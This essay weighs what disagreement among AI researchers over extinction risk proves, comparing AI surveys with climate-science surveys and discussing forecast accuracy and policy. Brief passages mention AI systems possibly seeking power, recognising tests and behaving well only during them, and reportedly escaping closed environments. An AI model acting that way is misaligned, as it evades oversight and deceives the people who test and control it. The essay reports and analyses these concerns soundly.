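In 1991, scientists who worked on climate were somewhat more likely to doubt the IPCC's forecast, although the difference may have been due to chance. Stewart and colleagues found no significant link between scepticism and how familiar scientists said they were with climate research.

In Field's survey, by contrast, respondents who knew the safety concepts were more concerned. But the two surveys measured different kinds of knowledge. Climate researchers mostly study how the climate behaves, while people who know about instrumental convergence have studied an argument for why AI might be dangerous. Knowledge of machine learning itself is closer to climate expertise, and Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. By that comparison, the people who knew most about the system were a little less worried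 in both surveys.

Neither link is well supported, since one depends on 13 sceptics and the other may depend heavily on seven safety researchers. The pattern in climate science also did not last. By 2009, the scientists who published most on climate change were the most likely to say that people were contributing significantly to it.

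## How forecasts have fared and whether AI opinion is converging

Some of the forecasts in these surveys are now old enough to compare with what happened. Climate scientists made their forecasts 35 years ago. Those from AI researchers are much more recent, but some have already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

### The climate forecasts of 1991

In NASA's temperature series, the planet has warmed by roughly 0.2°C to 0.25°C per decade since 1990. Stewart and colleagues asked scientists for their best estimate of the warming rate over the next century, and the appendix to their paper groups the 97 usable answers.

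| Best estimate, per decade | Scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 10% |
| 0.01°C to 0.10°C | 17 | 18% |
| 0.11°C to 0.20°C | 20 | 21% |
| 0.21°C to 0.30°C | 42 | 43% |
| More than 0.30°C | 8 | 8% |

Forty-seven scientists said 0.2°C or less and three gave a figure between 0.2°C and the IPCC's 0.3°C, so the median, the 49th answer from the bottom, was one of those three. The mean was just as close. It was 0.23°C per decade for the 89 scientists whom the team sorted into three groups, calculated by weighting each group's average estimate by its size.

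The scientists disagreed about whether the planet would warm by several degrees in a century or hardly at all, yet their median estimate has so far been about right. This is partly because the team entered the IPCC's figure for the IPCC's firmest supporters. But leaving out all 39 estimates of 0.3°C would lower the median only to between 0.11°C and 0.2°C.

Most of the scientists also judged their own uncertainty well, though their best estimates differed widely. Each had given a range that they thought had a 90% chance of including the true rate. At most five of the 100 ranges lie wholly above the observed rate and at most 11 lie wholly below it, so at least 84 include it.

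The 39 scientists who stressed uncertainty had the closest average forecast, at 0.19°C. The sceptics' average of 0.06°C is about a quarter of the observed rate. The group close to the IPCC averaged 0.33°C, about 0.1°C too high, although the IPCC's own figure assumed that nobody would limit emissions.

The ranking changes if we score the probabilities that scientists gave to the IPCC's range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the IPCC's range turns out to be right, the group close to the IPCC will score 0.04, the group that stressed uncertainty 0.22, and the sceptics 0.64.

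These scores are provisional because the observed rate is near the bottom of the range and about two-thirds of the century remains. If warming averaged 0.19°C per decade over the whole century, the scores would be 0.74, 0.32 and 0.08, and the sceptics would have done best.

The average view in a divided field can also be wrong. In the 1970s, the average forecast of the National Defense University's panel was 0.11°C of warming by 2000, but the northern hemisphere warmed considerably more.

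The success of the 1991 median is weak evidence about whether to trust the AI researchers' median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. A forecast of a rate can be off by a little or a lot, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But extinction either happens or does not, so neither outcome could show that 5% was a better estimate than 1% or 20%.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

The clearest test of AI forecasts so far is in mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people gave estimates for each task.

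One task was to solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by the start of 2026. Another task was to devise and prove theorems publishable in top journals, routinely and autonomously. Grace and colleagues combined the answers and found a 50% chance of publishable theorems in 22 years, or 2045, and of a solution to a long-standing problem in 27 years, or 2050.

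An AI system solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, 24 years before the forecast date of 2050. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the model attempt all six remaining prize problems, with up to 10,000 agents working at once for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

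In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The Navier–Stokes result fits the survey's wording better than the more famous Riemann proof. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the Riemann proof, so the system had a great deal of human input, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. OpenAI's agents had much less, although there is some doubt about how independent their work was. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York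 University had spent nearly a year on closely related questions, partly with OpenAI's tools. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models.

AI has also met most of the description of another milestone, proving publishable theorems, 19 years earlier than forecast. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. The remaining doubt is whether the system could choose which theorems were worth proving.

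Other forecasters expected a solution sooner than the AI researchers did, but their forecast was still too late. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024). That question is stricter in one respect, because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

The survey respondents also seem to have misjudged the order of events. Their combined forecast put HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, at 2047, three years before AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem. But AI solved such a problem while people still did many other tasks better. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered the two questions, and a problem that no mathematician had solved may not count as a task for human workers. Even so, probably few respondents expected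 AI to do so well in mathematics while still lagging elsewhere.

These examples are not a fair test of the whole survey. A 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of success by 2026, and people can easily notice the forecasts that events have overtaken while ignoring those that are still open. A proper score would cover all 39 tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which respondents expected in 2040. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, which suggests that the earlier respondents were too hopeful about some tasks.

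### Why a wrong date does not settle the risk

Researchers who misjudged how soon AI would solve hard mathematical problems may have misjudged its dangers too. But that error does not show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low.

Faster AI progress could suggest that estimates of extinction risk are too low, because it leaves less time to prepare and makes dangerous systems more likely to arrive within any fixed period. When participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, both groups became more worried, but most of the disagreement between them remained.

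A researcher who put the chance of disaster at 5% on the AI Impacts question without a time limit could change their forecast for the arrival of powerful systems from 2060 to 2030 without changing that estimate.

AI's success in mathematics is also weak evidence about whether people can control it. A computer can check a proof line by line, whatever produced it, but nobody can check in advance whether a system that surpasses people will keep doing what people want. By comparison, the IPCC's 1990 forecast of 0.3°C of warming per decade has so far been too high, but the IPCC was right that emissions would warm the planet.

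In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results from its 2022 tournament. Experts and superforecasters nearly tied on short-range questions, so the results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. A large gap in accuracy would have been the best evidence about which group to trust on extinction, but it would still have been weak evidence, because skill at forecasting the next three years may not carry over to an unprecedented event later in the century.

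### How AI researchers' answers have moved

AI Impacts asked many of the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The table gives the main results, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of extremely bad outcomes | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving extremely bad outcomes 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
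| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want safety research prioritised more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median for extremely bad outcomes did not change in seven years. The 2019 survey by another team found a median of 2%, which does not suggest a trend either. Opinions about an intelligence explosion were almost as stable. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

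The mean estimate and the share of researchers giving 10% or more both fell between 2022 and 2023. The fall in the share is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Since the median stayed the same, the mean must have fallen mostly because fewer people gave very high answers. Opinion therefore probably converged slightly, in the direction of less concern.

The lower mean in 2023 may also reflect who finished the questionnaire. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. If less worried people were more likely to give up in 2022, the mean that year would have been too high. The larger number of conferences in 2023 is a less likely cause, because respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Grace and colleagues also found that the average probabilities given to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes had both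 fallen slightly, so researchers had not simply become more optimistic.

The fall is surprising because the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. If researchers became more concerned whenever they expected faster progress, their estimates of disaster should have risen. Governments' new interest in AI safety may have reassured some of them. Three concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration gave that reason for lowering their estimates. The AI Impacts surveys did not include a question about why respondents' opinions had changed.

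Even the forecasts about speed did not always move in the same direction. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, a question that sounds almost the same as the one about HLMI. The expected date moved from the late 2130s in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. Small changes in any one of these forecasts therefore deserve little weight.

Of the trends in AI researchers' opinions, growing support for safety research most resembles the steady rise in climate scientists' acceptance of human causes. Nearly all of the increase came before the summer of 2022, and so before ChatGPT. The real change may be larger than the results show, because respondents compared the priority they wanted with the current one, and safety research was a much smaller field in 2016. But they were not asked about a budget or any sacrifice, so this could be another case of the "empty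 agreement" that Stewart and colleagues suspected among climate scientists.

AI researchers' answers on extinction have not followed the climate trend. Acceptance of human-caused warming rose in each of Bray and von Storch's five surveys, whereas the median AI answer on extinction stayed flat and the mean fell. However, the climate surveys cover 20 years and the AI surveys only seven, and the spread of climate scientists' answers on human causes hardly changed in the first seven years. Climate scientists' answers about catastrophe, which is a better match for extinction, have still not clearly converged.

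The published AI series also ends in October 2023, so it cannot show how researchers reacted to the mathematical results of 2026 or to anything else in the past three years.

### A panel that answers every month

A newer project may show such reactions more clearly. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), these experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, answer monthly surveys about what they expect of AI and why.

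Because a panel questions the same people repeatedly, researchers can see whether individuals have changed their minds and whether people who disagreed have moved closer together. In the AI Impacts surveys, different people answer each time, so a change in the average may come from a change of respondents. Many of the panel's questions also concern events that could happen within a few years, so the institute can compare people's accuracy with their opinions about long-term risk.

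LEAP's experts are a different population from the AI Impacts respondents. *AI for Science* (2025), the report on LEAP's second wave, lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 were industry professionals. The other 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks. A change in the panel's average could therefore come mainly from people who do not build or study AI systems.

The panel is also too new to show a trend. Its eighth wave, described in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), was the first to repeat a question from the first wave. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which asked about the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. Asking the same people these questions again every year or two would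 be the most direct test of whether opinion on catastrophe is converging.

### What could play the part of the temperature record

Climate scientists came to agree on the cause of warming partly because they could measure a relevant quantity every year and because the competing explanations predicted different measurements.

For AI, the nearest equivalent would be repeated tests of whether people can understand and control the systems they build. The 2023 survey already contains some predictions that could be tested. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of those who answered, 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, 20% gave it even odds, and the rest thought it likely. Researchers can check these answers in just over a year.

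Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Opinions on this trait varied widely, and it is central to a well-known argument for extinction risk. Running the same tests for this behaviour on each new model could show whether it becomes more common as systems improve.

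The incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic are a start, but the companies choose which incidents to publish, so the reports lack the fixed method that an AI equivalent of the climate temperature record would need.

Better measurements might not bring the two sides together, because both can expect the same results for now. Many of the people most worried about extinction expect the worst problems only after AI surpasses human ability. Good behaviour in weaker systems would not reassure them much, especially if a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Sceptics could see bad behaviour in today's systems as a fault that engineers will fix. Participants in the adversarial collaboration found no single question likely to close much of the gap.

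Extinction forecasts cannot be tested against repeated outcomes, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to revise an estimate. Years without extinction are very weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one researcher thinks AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction over the next century, spread evenly, and another thinks the chance is close to zero. The first would put the chance of avoiding extinction over the next ten years at about 98%, and the second at nearly 100%, so a safe decade would hardly show which of them was right. It would show even less if the first researcher thought most of the danger came after 2050.

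Smaller accidents are easier to count, and LEAP's ninth wave also included a question about a smaller AI harm event. Engineers in other industries use minor failures to estimate the chance of major ones, but they usually know how one leads to the other. AI researchers do not yet agree on how, or whether, a minor loss of control could lead to a permanent one.

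## Whether disagreement is evidence against the risk

Better measurements could take years to bring AI researchers closer together, and anyone who needs an opinion sooner has to decide what to make of the split itself. People who find it reassuring rely on an argument of this kind:

1. If advanced AI posed a real danger of human extinction, the experts on AI would have recognised it and agreed about it by now.
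2. They have not agreed about it.
3. So AI probably does not pose such a danger.

A danger can be real even if no catastrophe follows, since a hazard with a true 5% chance of causing one usually won't. Here, a danger counts as real if people with much better evidence would later say that the warning had justified precautions; otherwise, the warning was a false alarm.

Whether researchers agree depends on how close their answers must be. The philosopher Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, defines one kind of consensus as a large proportion of a group giving nearly the same probability. AI researchers do not meet that standard on extinction. But nine in ten respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 25%, so they agree on that less precise claim. This agreement is not reassuring, since few people would cross a bridge just because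 nine in ten engineers put its chance of collapse below 25%.

Someone who trusts AI researchers to notice a real danger also has reason to take their estimates of its probability seriously. In 2023, those estimates averaged between 9% and 19%, depending on the question. Treating disagreement as evidence against the risk means ignoring the size of the estimates and considering only that they differ.

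Disagreement should also make both sides less confident. Dellsén describes the case for becoming less sure of a view when someone equally well informed and competent holds the opposite one. If that is right, a researcher who puts the risk at 99% should lower the estimate, and one who puts it at zero should raise it.

### What a split is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio shows how far the split should change anyone's mind. It is the probability of finding divided experts if the hazard is real, divided by the probability of finding them if the warning is a false alarm. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

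new odds = original odds × P(divided | real hazard) / P(divided | false alarm)

Suppose experts are divided early on over 90% of real hazards and 80% of false alarms. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the true ones. If 100 out of 1,000 warnings are real, experts will be divided over 90 of the real hazards and 720 of the 900 false alarms. Of those 810 warnings, 90, or about 11%, are real. Someone who began with a 10% probability that a warning was real should therefore move to about 11% on learning that experts are divided.

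Swapping the two percentages lowers the 10% to 9%. Either way, the disagreement barely changes the estimate, because disagreement is common whether or not the hazard is real.

The result changes if the field is mature, because experts have had the time and tools to recognise a real hazard. The table adds two versions of a mature field, also with invented figures.

| Assumption | Real hazards with divided experts | False alarms with divided experts | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
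|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New field | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 11% | 53% |
| New field, percentages swapped | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 9% | 47% |
| Mature field, false alarms linger | 10% | 50% | 0.20 | 2% | 17% |
| Mature field, experts settle both | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 10% | 50% |

In the third row, the sceptics have a good argument because a split among experts cuts a 10% probability that the hazard is real to about 2%. In the last row, experts recognise real hazards just as well as in the third, but they are equally good at dismissing false alarms, so a remaining split is not evidence either way. The sceptical argument therefore works only if the field is mature and false alarms divide its experts for longer than real hazards do.

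There is some reason to expect disagreement to last longer over a false alarm than over a real hazard. Evidence of a real hazard tends to build up over time, whereas a false alarm is hard to refute, because years without harm do not rule out harm later. Still, a false alarm in a mature field would probably leave only a small group of believers and a large majority who had dismissed it, but 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

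Suppose a reader is unsure whether AI research is mature, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it resembles the third row and an 80% chance that it resembles the first. Real hazards would then divide experts 74% of the time (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90%), and so would false alarms (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80%), so the split would leave her 10% estimate unchanged. If she thought the two cases equally likely, her estimate would fall to about 8%. She would have to be fairly sure that the field is mature before the split lowered her estimate much.

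A scientific field can also mature slowly. In 1996, climate scientists were still almost evenly divided on whether climate change was mostly human-caused, six years after the IPCC's first report and 17 years after the Charney panel estimated how strongly the planet would respond to carbon dioxide.

### Is AI research mature?

The sceptical argument requires AI research to be mature enough to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems. Companies build systems that prove famous theorems, and they improve them every year, but that shows a different kind of maturity. O'Donovan and colleagues quote one of the researchers surveyed at University College London (UCL): "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI."

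In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine physicists who can "grow" nuclear bombs without knowing how they work. Two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the bombs may give off radiation that kills distant civilians, while the rest call this ridiculous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody should find this disagreement comforting, and that engineers should probably stop growing larger bombs.

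Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the split fits an immature field, but it is only modest evidence of one. In the invented figures, with a 10% prior, experts would be divided over 81% of warnings in the new field (first row) and 46% in the mature field (third row). A reader who initially thought the two equally likely and then found a split should lower her probability that the field is mature from 50% to about 36%. An immature field can just as well be working on a harmless technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the split does not establish their thesis.

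The two-thirds figure is the weakest part of their story. It corresponds to the three winners of the Turing Award for work that began the modern era of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of the danger, while Yann LeCun dismisses it. In the much larger AI Impacts sample, most researchers gave the danger a low probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example that helps the sceptics. They say that roughly 100 out of 100 Manhattan Project scientists would have called global thermonuclear war a substantial risk of global catastrophe. If so, experts can agree early on about a real danger. But this is their estimate, not a survey result, and those scientists understood a weapon whose purpose was destruction.

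Experts agreed less readily about another nuclear hazard, exposure to radiation. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report in which leading geneticists presented a united position on it. Drawing on a historical study by John Beatty, Miller shows in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that the geneticists had hidden major disagreements about safe levels of exposure. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty. Someone who relied on the report alone would have concluded that experts agreed early about this hazard. Any tally of how often real hazards divide experts could include similar mistakes.

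Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to assess the arguments for themselves. That is reasonable for people with the time and training, but Dellsén doubts that laypeople can usually judge how well varied evidence supports a scientific theory. They would almost have to become amateur scientists to do so, and most people look to expert agreement because they cannot judge the evidence themselves.

### Researchers' priorities and "normal technology"

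O'Donovan and colleagues found that few of their respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, which they think shows that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology".

Their case is better than the bare argument from disagreement because it does not require experts to agree. People who work with a technology every day know its ordinary failures, so what they pay attention to is some guide to where the problems are. The team also cites an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers who do not expect AGI have little reason to rank losing control of it first. However, the survey predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and researchers might answer differently if asked again.

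Few climate scientists in 1996 named climate change as humanity's most pressing issue, which is a reason for caution about treating a low ranking as evidence against a risk. The AI result is somewhat stronger evidence, because UCL's respondents chose among worries about AI alone, while the climate scientists could name any problem, including war and overpopulation. But how researchers rank a risk doesn't show how likely they think it is.

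O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They think their survey supports this, but it was a poor test because it mainly compared researchers with the general public, not with people one step removed. The finding is a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster or safety from executives and commentators. It doesn't make safety more likely, since researchers who are unsure what a system will do cannot rule out disaster.

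### Probabilities without a method

The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who object to extinction estimates altogether. They argue in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only from past cases, a theory, or personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

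Astronomers can combine past cases with theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they work out how often larger ones occur, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nothing similar exists for AI, where the unknowns include technical progress and government decisions.

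Estimates of extinction risk rest on judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. An individual expert's figures can vary too. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hinton's "independent personal assessment" of more than 50%, but in September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was not unreasonable. He may have changed his mind, or allowed for colleagues' opinions in one figure but not the other.

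We cannot tell whose judgement to trust from a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor demonstrate this with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she hugely overestimates risks of one in a million. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the forecasters apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

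This is a strong case against treating 5% as a measurement. It is an equally strong case against treating disagreement as evidence against the risk, which assumes that AI researchers could have detected the danger. If they had no method for detecting it, they would likely disagree whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and their disagreement is little evidence either way.

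Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that the estimates are probably too high. People often enter AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and some members of the safety community treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. There are also pressures to give low estimates. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against relying on people with a financial stake in a technology, and many AI researchers have one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation in a footnote but set them aside because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about policy, so it cannot show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

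Aryeh Englander, a reader, made a related objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable but asked whether uncertainty weakens both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They promised to defend it in a later essay. Without that defence, there is no more reason to believe it than the estimates they reject.

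### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

Others accept that this question might have experts but deny that AI researchers are those experts. A researcher can know how to train a model without knowing how institutions respond to a crisis or how a more capable system would behave over decades. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky puts "experts" in quotation marks in the title and asks why there is no robust expert consensus on when AI might transform the world.

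If AI researchers are not experts on extinction, their disagreement is no more informative than disagreement among other well-educated people. The sceptical argument then fails, but so does any appeal to "thousands of AI scientists" as proof of danger. Grace's narrower point, that some people who work in AI are worried, would still hold.

It would be a mistake to dismiss AI researchers' expertise entirely. They know more than most people about technical questions that bear on how a catastrophe could happen, such as whether training can give a system aims its designers did not intend. They have no comparable advantage in predicting how governments would respond.

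### Climate as a chosen example

People who compare AI with climate change have chosen a warning that proved right, which makes the comparison look more worrying than it should. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could choose a warning that proved wrong and show that experts were divided over that one too.

In 1978, scientists on an American panel were split between those who expected global cooling and those who expected warming, though they worked in the same field with the same measurements. The warning about cooling faded, and the one about warming turned out to be sound. Anyone judging at the time by the disagreement alone would have had to treat the two warnings alike.

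The selection objection is correct that one or two examples cannot establish frequencies. A fair estimate would start from a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which would prove correct, including those that experts dismissed so quickly that few people remember them. Omitting the dismissed warnings would make false alarms seem to divide experts more often than they do.

The sceptical argument assumes that experts would have agreed by now if the danger were real. A single real hazard that divided its experts for years is enough to disprove this as a general rule. Climate change is such a hazard, and it disproves the rule even though the example was chosen because of how it turned out. Finding more false alarms would not restore the rule, although it would show that disagreement is no reason for alarm either.

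### What climate scientists already shared

A deeper objection is that the two fields were divided in different ways. In the surveys that Stewart and colleagues compared, climate scientists disputed the amount of warming, but nearly all accepted the greenhouse principle. They also shared a temperature record and the basic physics of how gases absorb heat, so most could say what kind of evidence would change their estimates.

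AI researchers agree on much of the mathematics of training models, but they don't agree as widely on any claim about the danger. Field found that 51% of his 111 respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems, while 37% thought that future systems would be tools without goals of their own. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. These researchers disagree about whether the mechanism behind the danger exists, which is closer to a dispute about whether the greenhouse effect is real than to one about whether warming will reach 2°C or 4°C.

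Those who are worried can reply that evidence of the mechanism has begun to appear. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Buntz, Hinton pointed to AI systems that had escaped the closed environments where companies were running them, and described them as "doing things people did not intend them to do". Such incidents show that control of present systems sometimes fails, but not yet that failures grow more serious as systems improve, which a theory of loss of control would have to predict.

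The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change helps explain why a shared theory matters. As Dellsén summarises it, scientists in a settled field work within a paradigm, a common set of theories, definitions, methods and model solutions. They usually agree because the paradigm largely determines which new claims they accept. Without a paradigm, disagreement can persist because researchers lack common standards for settling it. By this account, climate scientists in 1991 already had most of a paradigm and were working out its consequences, while researchers who argue about AI and extinction do not have one.

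A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at Normal Tech points out that climate scientists can define a world without precautions by assuming that emissions continue as usual, and then calculate the warming. For AI it is hard to say what "without precautions" would mean, because companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful. Two researchers who give different estimates of the risk may be assuming different amounts of this work.

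Without a shared theory, there is less reason to expect AI researchers to converge as climate scientists did, because they may have no evidence equivalent to the temperature record. The lack of a theory also justifies a lower starting probability for the risk, since a warning without an accepted mechanism deserves less initial trust than one based on established physics. But it makes disagreement even weaker evidence against the risk, because experts who lack a shared theory are less able to recognise a real danger.

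Dellsén describes how agreement also spreads through trust. Most scientists do not examine every theory themselves but accept the conclusions of colleagues who have, so a small group can quickly bring a whole field to agreement. When the people who have looked most closely disagree, everyone else either suspends judgement or splits along similar lines. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have given conflicting assessments of the risk for years. A survey of thousands of AI researchers may therefore contain far fewer independent judgements than respondents, and the split in its results may largely reflect the dispute among a few prominent people.

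### When agreement would mean something

Philosophers have written more about what consensus proves than about what a lack of it proves, and one of their results is easy to misapply to AI risk. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Dellsén argues that agreement on one claim is more credible when the same experts disagree about neighbouring claims. This holds only if such disagreement is more probable when the evidence justifies the agreed claim than when it does not. He thinks this is usually true, because a group that agrees on an unjustified claim probably agrees too easily and would have agreed on the neighbouring claims as well.

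To use invented figures, suppose a layperson is 80% confident that the evidence justifies a consensus. Suppose also that the chance of disagreement about related claims is 60% if the evidence justifies a consensus and 30% if it does not. Finding such disagreement then doubles her odds from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises her confidence to 89%.

Dellsén's argument supports the greenhouse principle, which nearly all scientists accepted in 1990 while disagreeing about the amount of warming. It does not support the claims that experts dispute, so it does not make the split over extinction evidence of danger. There is also no obvious agreed claim about AI risk for it to strengthen. The 70% of researchers who want safety research to have more priority fall short of the near-unanimity Dellsén has in mind, and his argument covers only factual questions, not research priorities. It does undermine sceptics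 who dismiss everything AI researchers agree on because they disagree about extinction.

Miller gives three conditions under which agreement indicates knowledge rather than a shared bias or interest: the experts use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts, several different kinds of evidence point the same way, and the experts come from varied social backgrounds. Each is a matter of degree. By 2013 climate scientists did well on the second, since satellites, balloons, thermometers and simulations all supported a human cause of warming.

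If AI researchers agreed tomorrow that AI was dangerous, or that it was safe, they would still lack common standards for judging an unprecedented risk and several independent lines of evidence about it. Their social backgrounds are diverse in some respects but not others. The respondents to the UCL survey worked in 92 countries, but 81% were men, and O'Donovan and colleagues expect the growing role of companies to make researchers' opinions harder to hear.

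Hinton and Ng have called for a consensus like that of climate scientists, Analytics India Magazine reported. Miller's analysis also raises a difficulty for this proposal. A united front may be useful in politics, but people don't learn anything by agreeing in order to present one, as the geneticists of 1956 showed. The public could learn more from an open account of which steps in the argument AI researchers disagree about than from a joint statement that hides the disagreement.

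### From divided belief to policy

People can agree to act on a danger without agreeing on how large it is. The scientists surveyed by Stewart and colleagues were divided over the IPCC's forecast, but 75% of them rejected delay, more than half of those strongly. Most AI researchers likewise want society to give safety research more priority. Only 17% of Field's respondents thought safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, although far more thought that people overstate the catastrophic risks.

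Researchers who disagree about the size of the risk can still support some of the same measures. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% would expect it to remove two percentage points, while one who puts it at 1% would expect it to remove a tenth of a point. If both weigh costs against expected losses and value the loss equally, the first should accept any cost up to 2% of the value at stake, and the second any cost up to 0.1%. Both would therefore accept the measure if it cost less than 0.1%, and they would disagree only if it cost between 0.1% and 2%.

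The calculation breaks down if someone treats extinction as an unlimited loss, perhaps because it would prevent all future lives, since even a tiny probability would then justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. They also point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% probability has drastic implications, so a government that relies on such a number needs good grounds for it.

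General support for safety also does not show which measures researchers would accept, and the AI field shows a sign of the "empty agreement" that Stewart and colleagues described. Some people who fear catastrophe want to restrict the open release of advanced models, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Most of the UCL respondents, however, thought advanced models should be open source. The samples differ, and the UCL team did not define "open source", but many researchers who favour safety in general would probably oppose this restriction.

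Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. They write that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned open models would have to explain to the companies and users harmed by the ban why a speculative risk justified their losses.

The principle that governments should not act on controversial beliefs has merit, but the climate case shows the harm of applying it strictly. In 1991, reasonable scientists could reject the claim that humans were causing warming, and a government that waited until few still did would have delayed limits on emissions for more than a decade. Waiting also exposes people to a risk they have not accepted. Someone who fears advanced AI can object that the companies building it are also relying on a controversial belief, that they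 will be able to control it.

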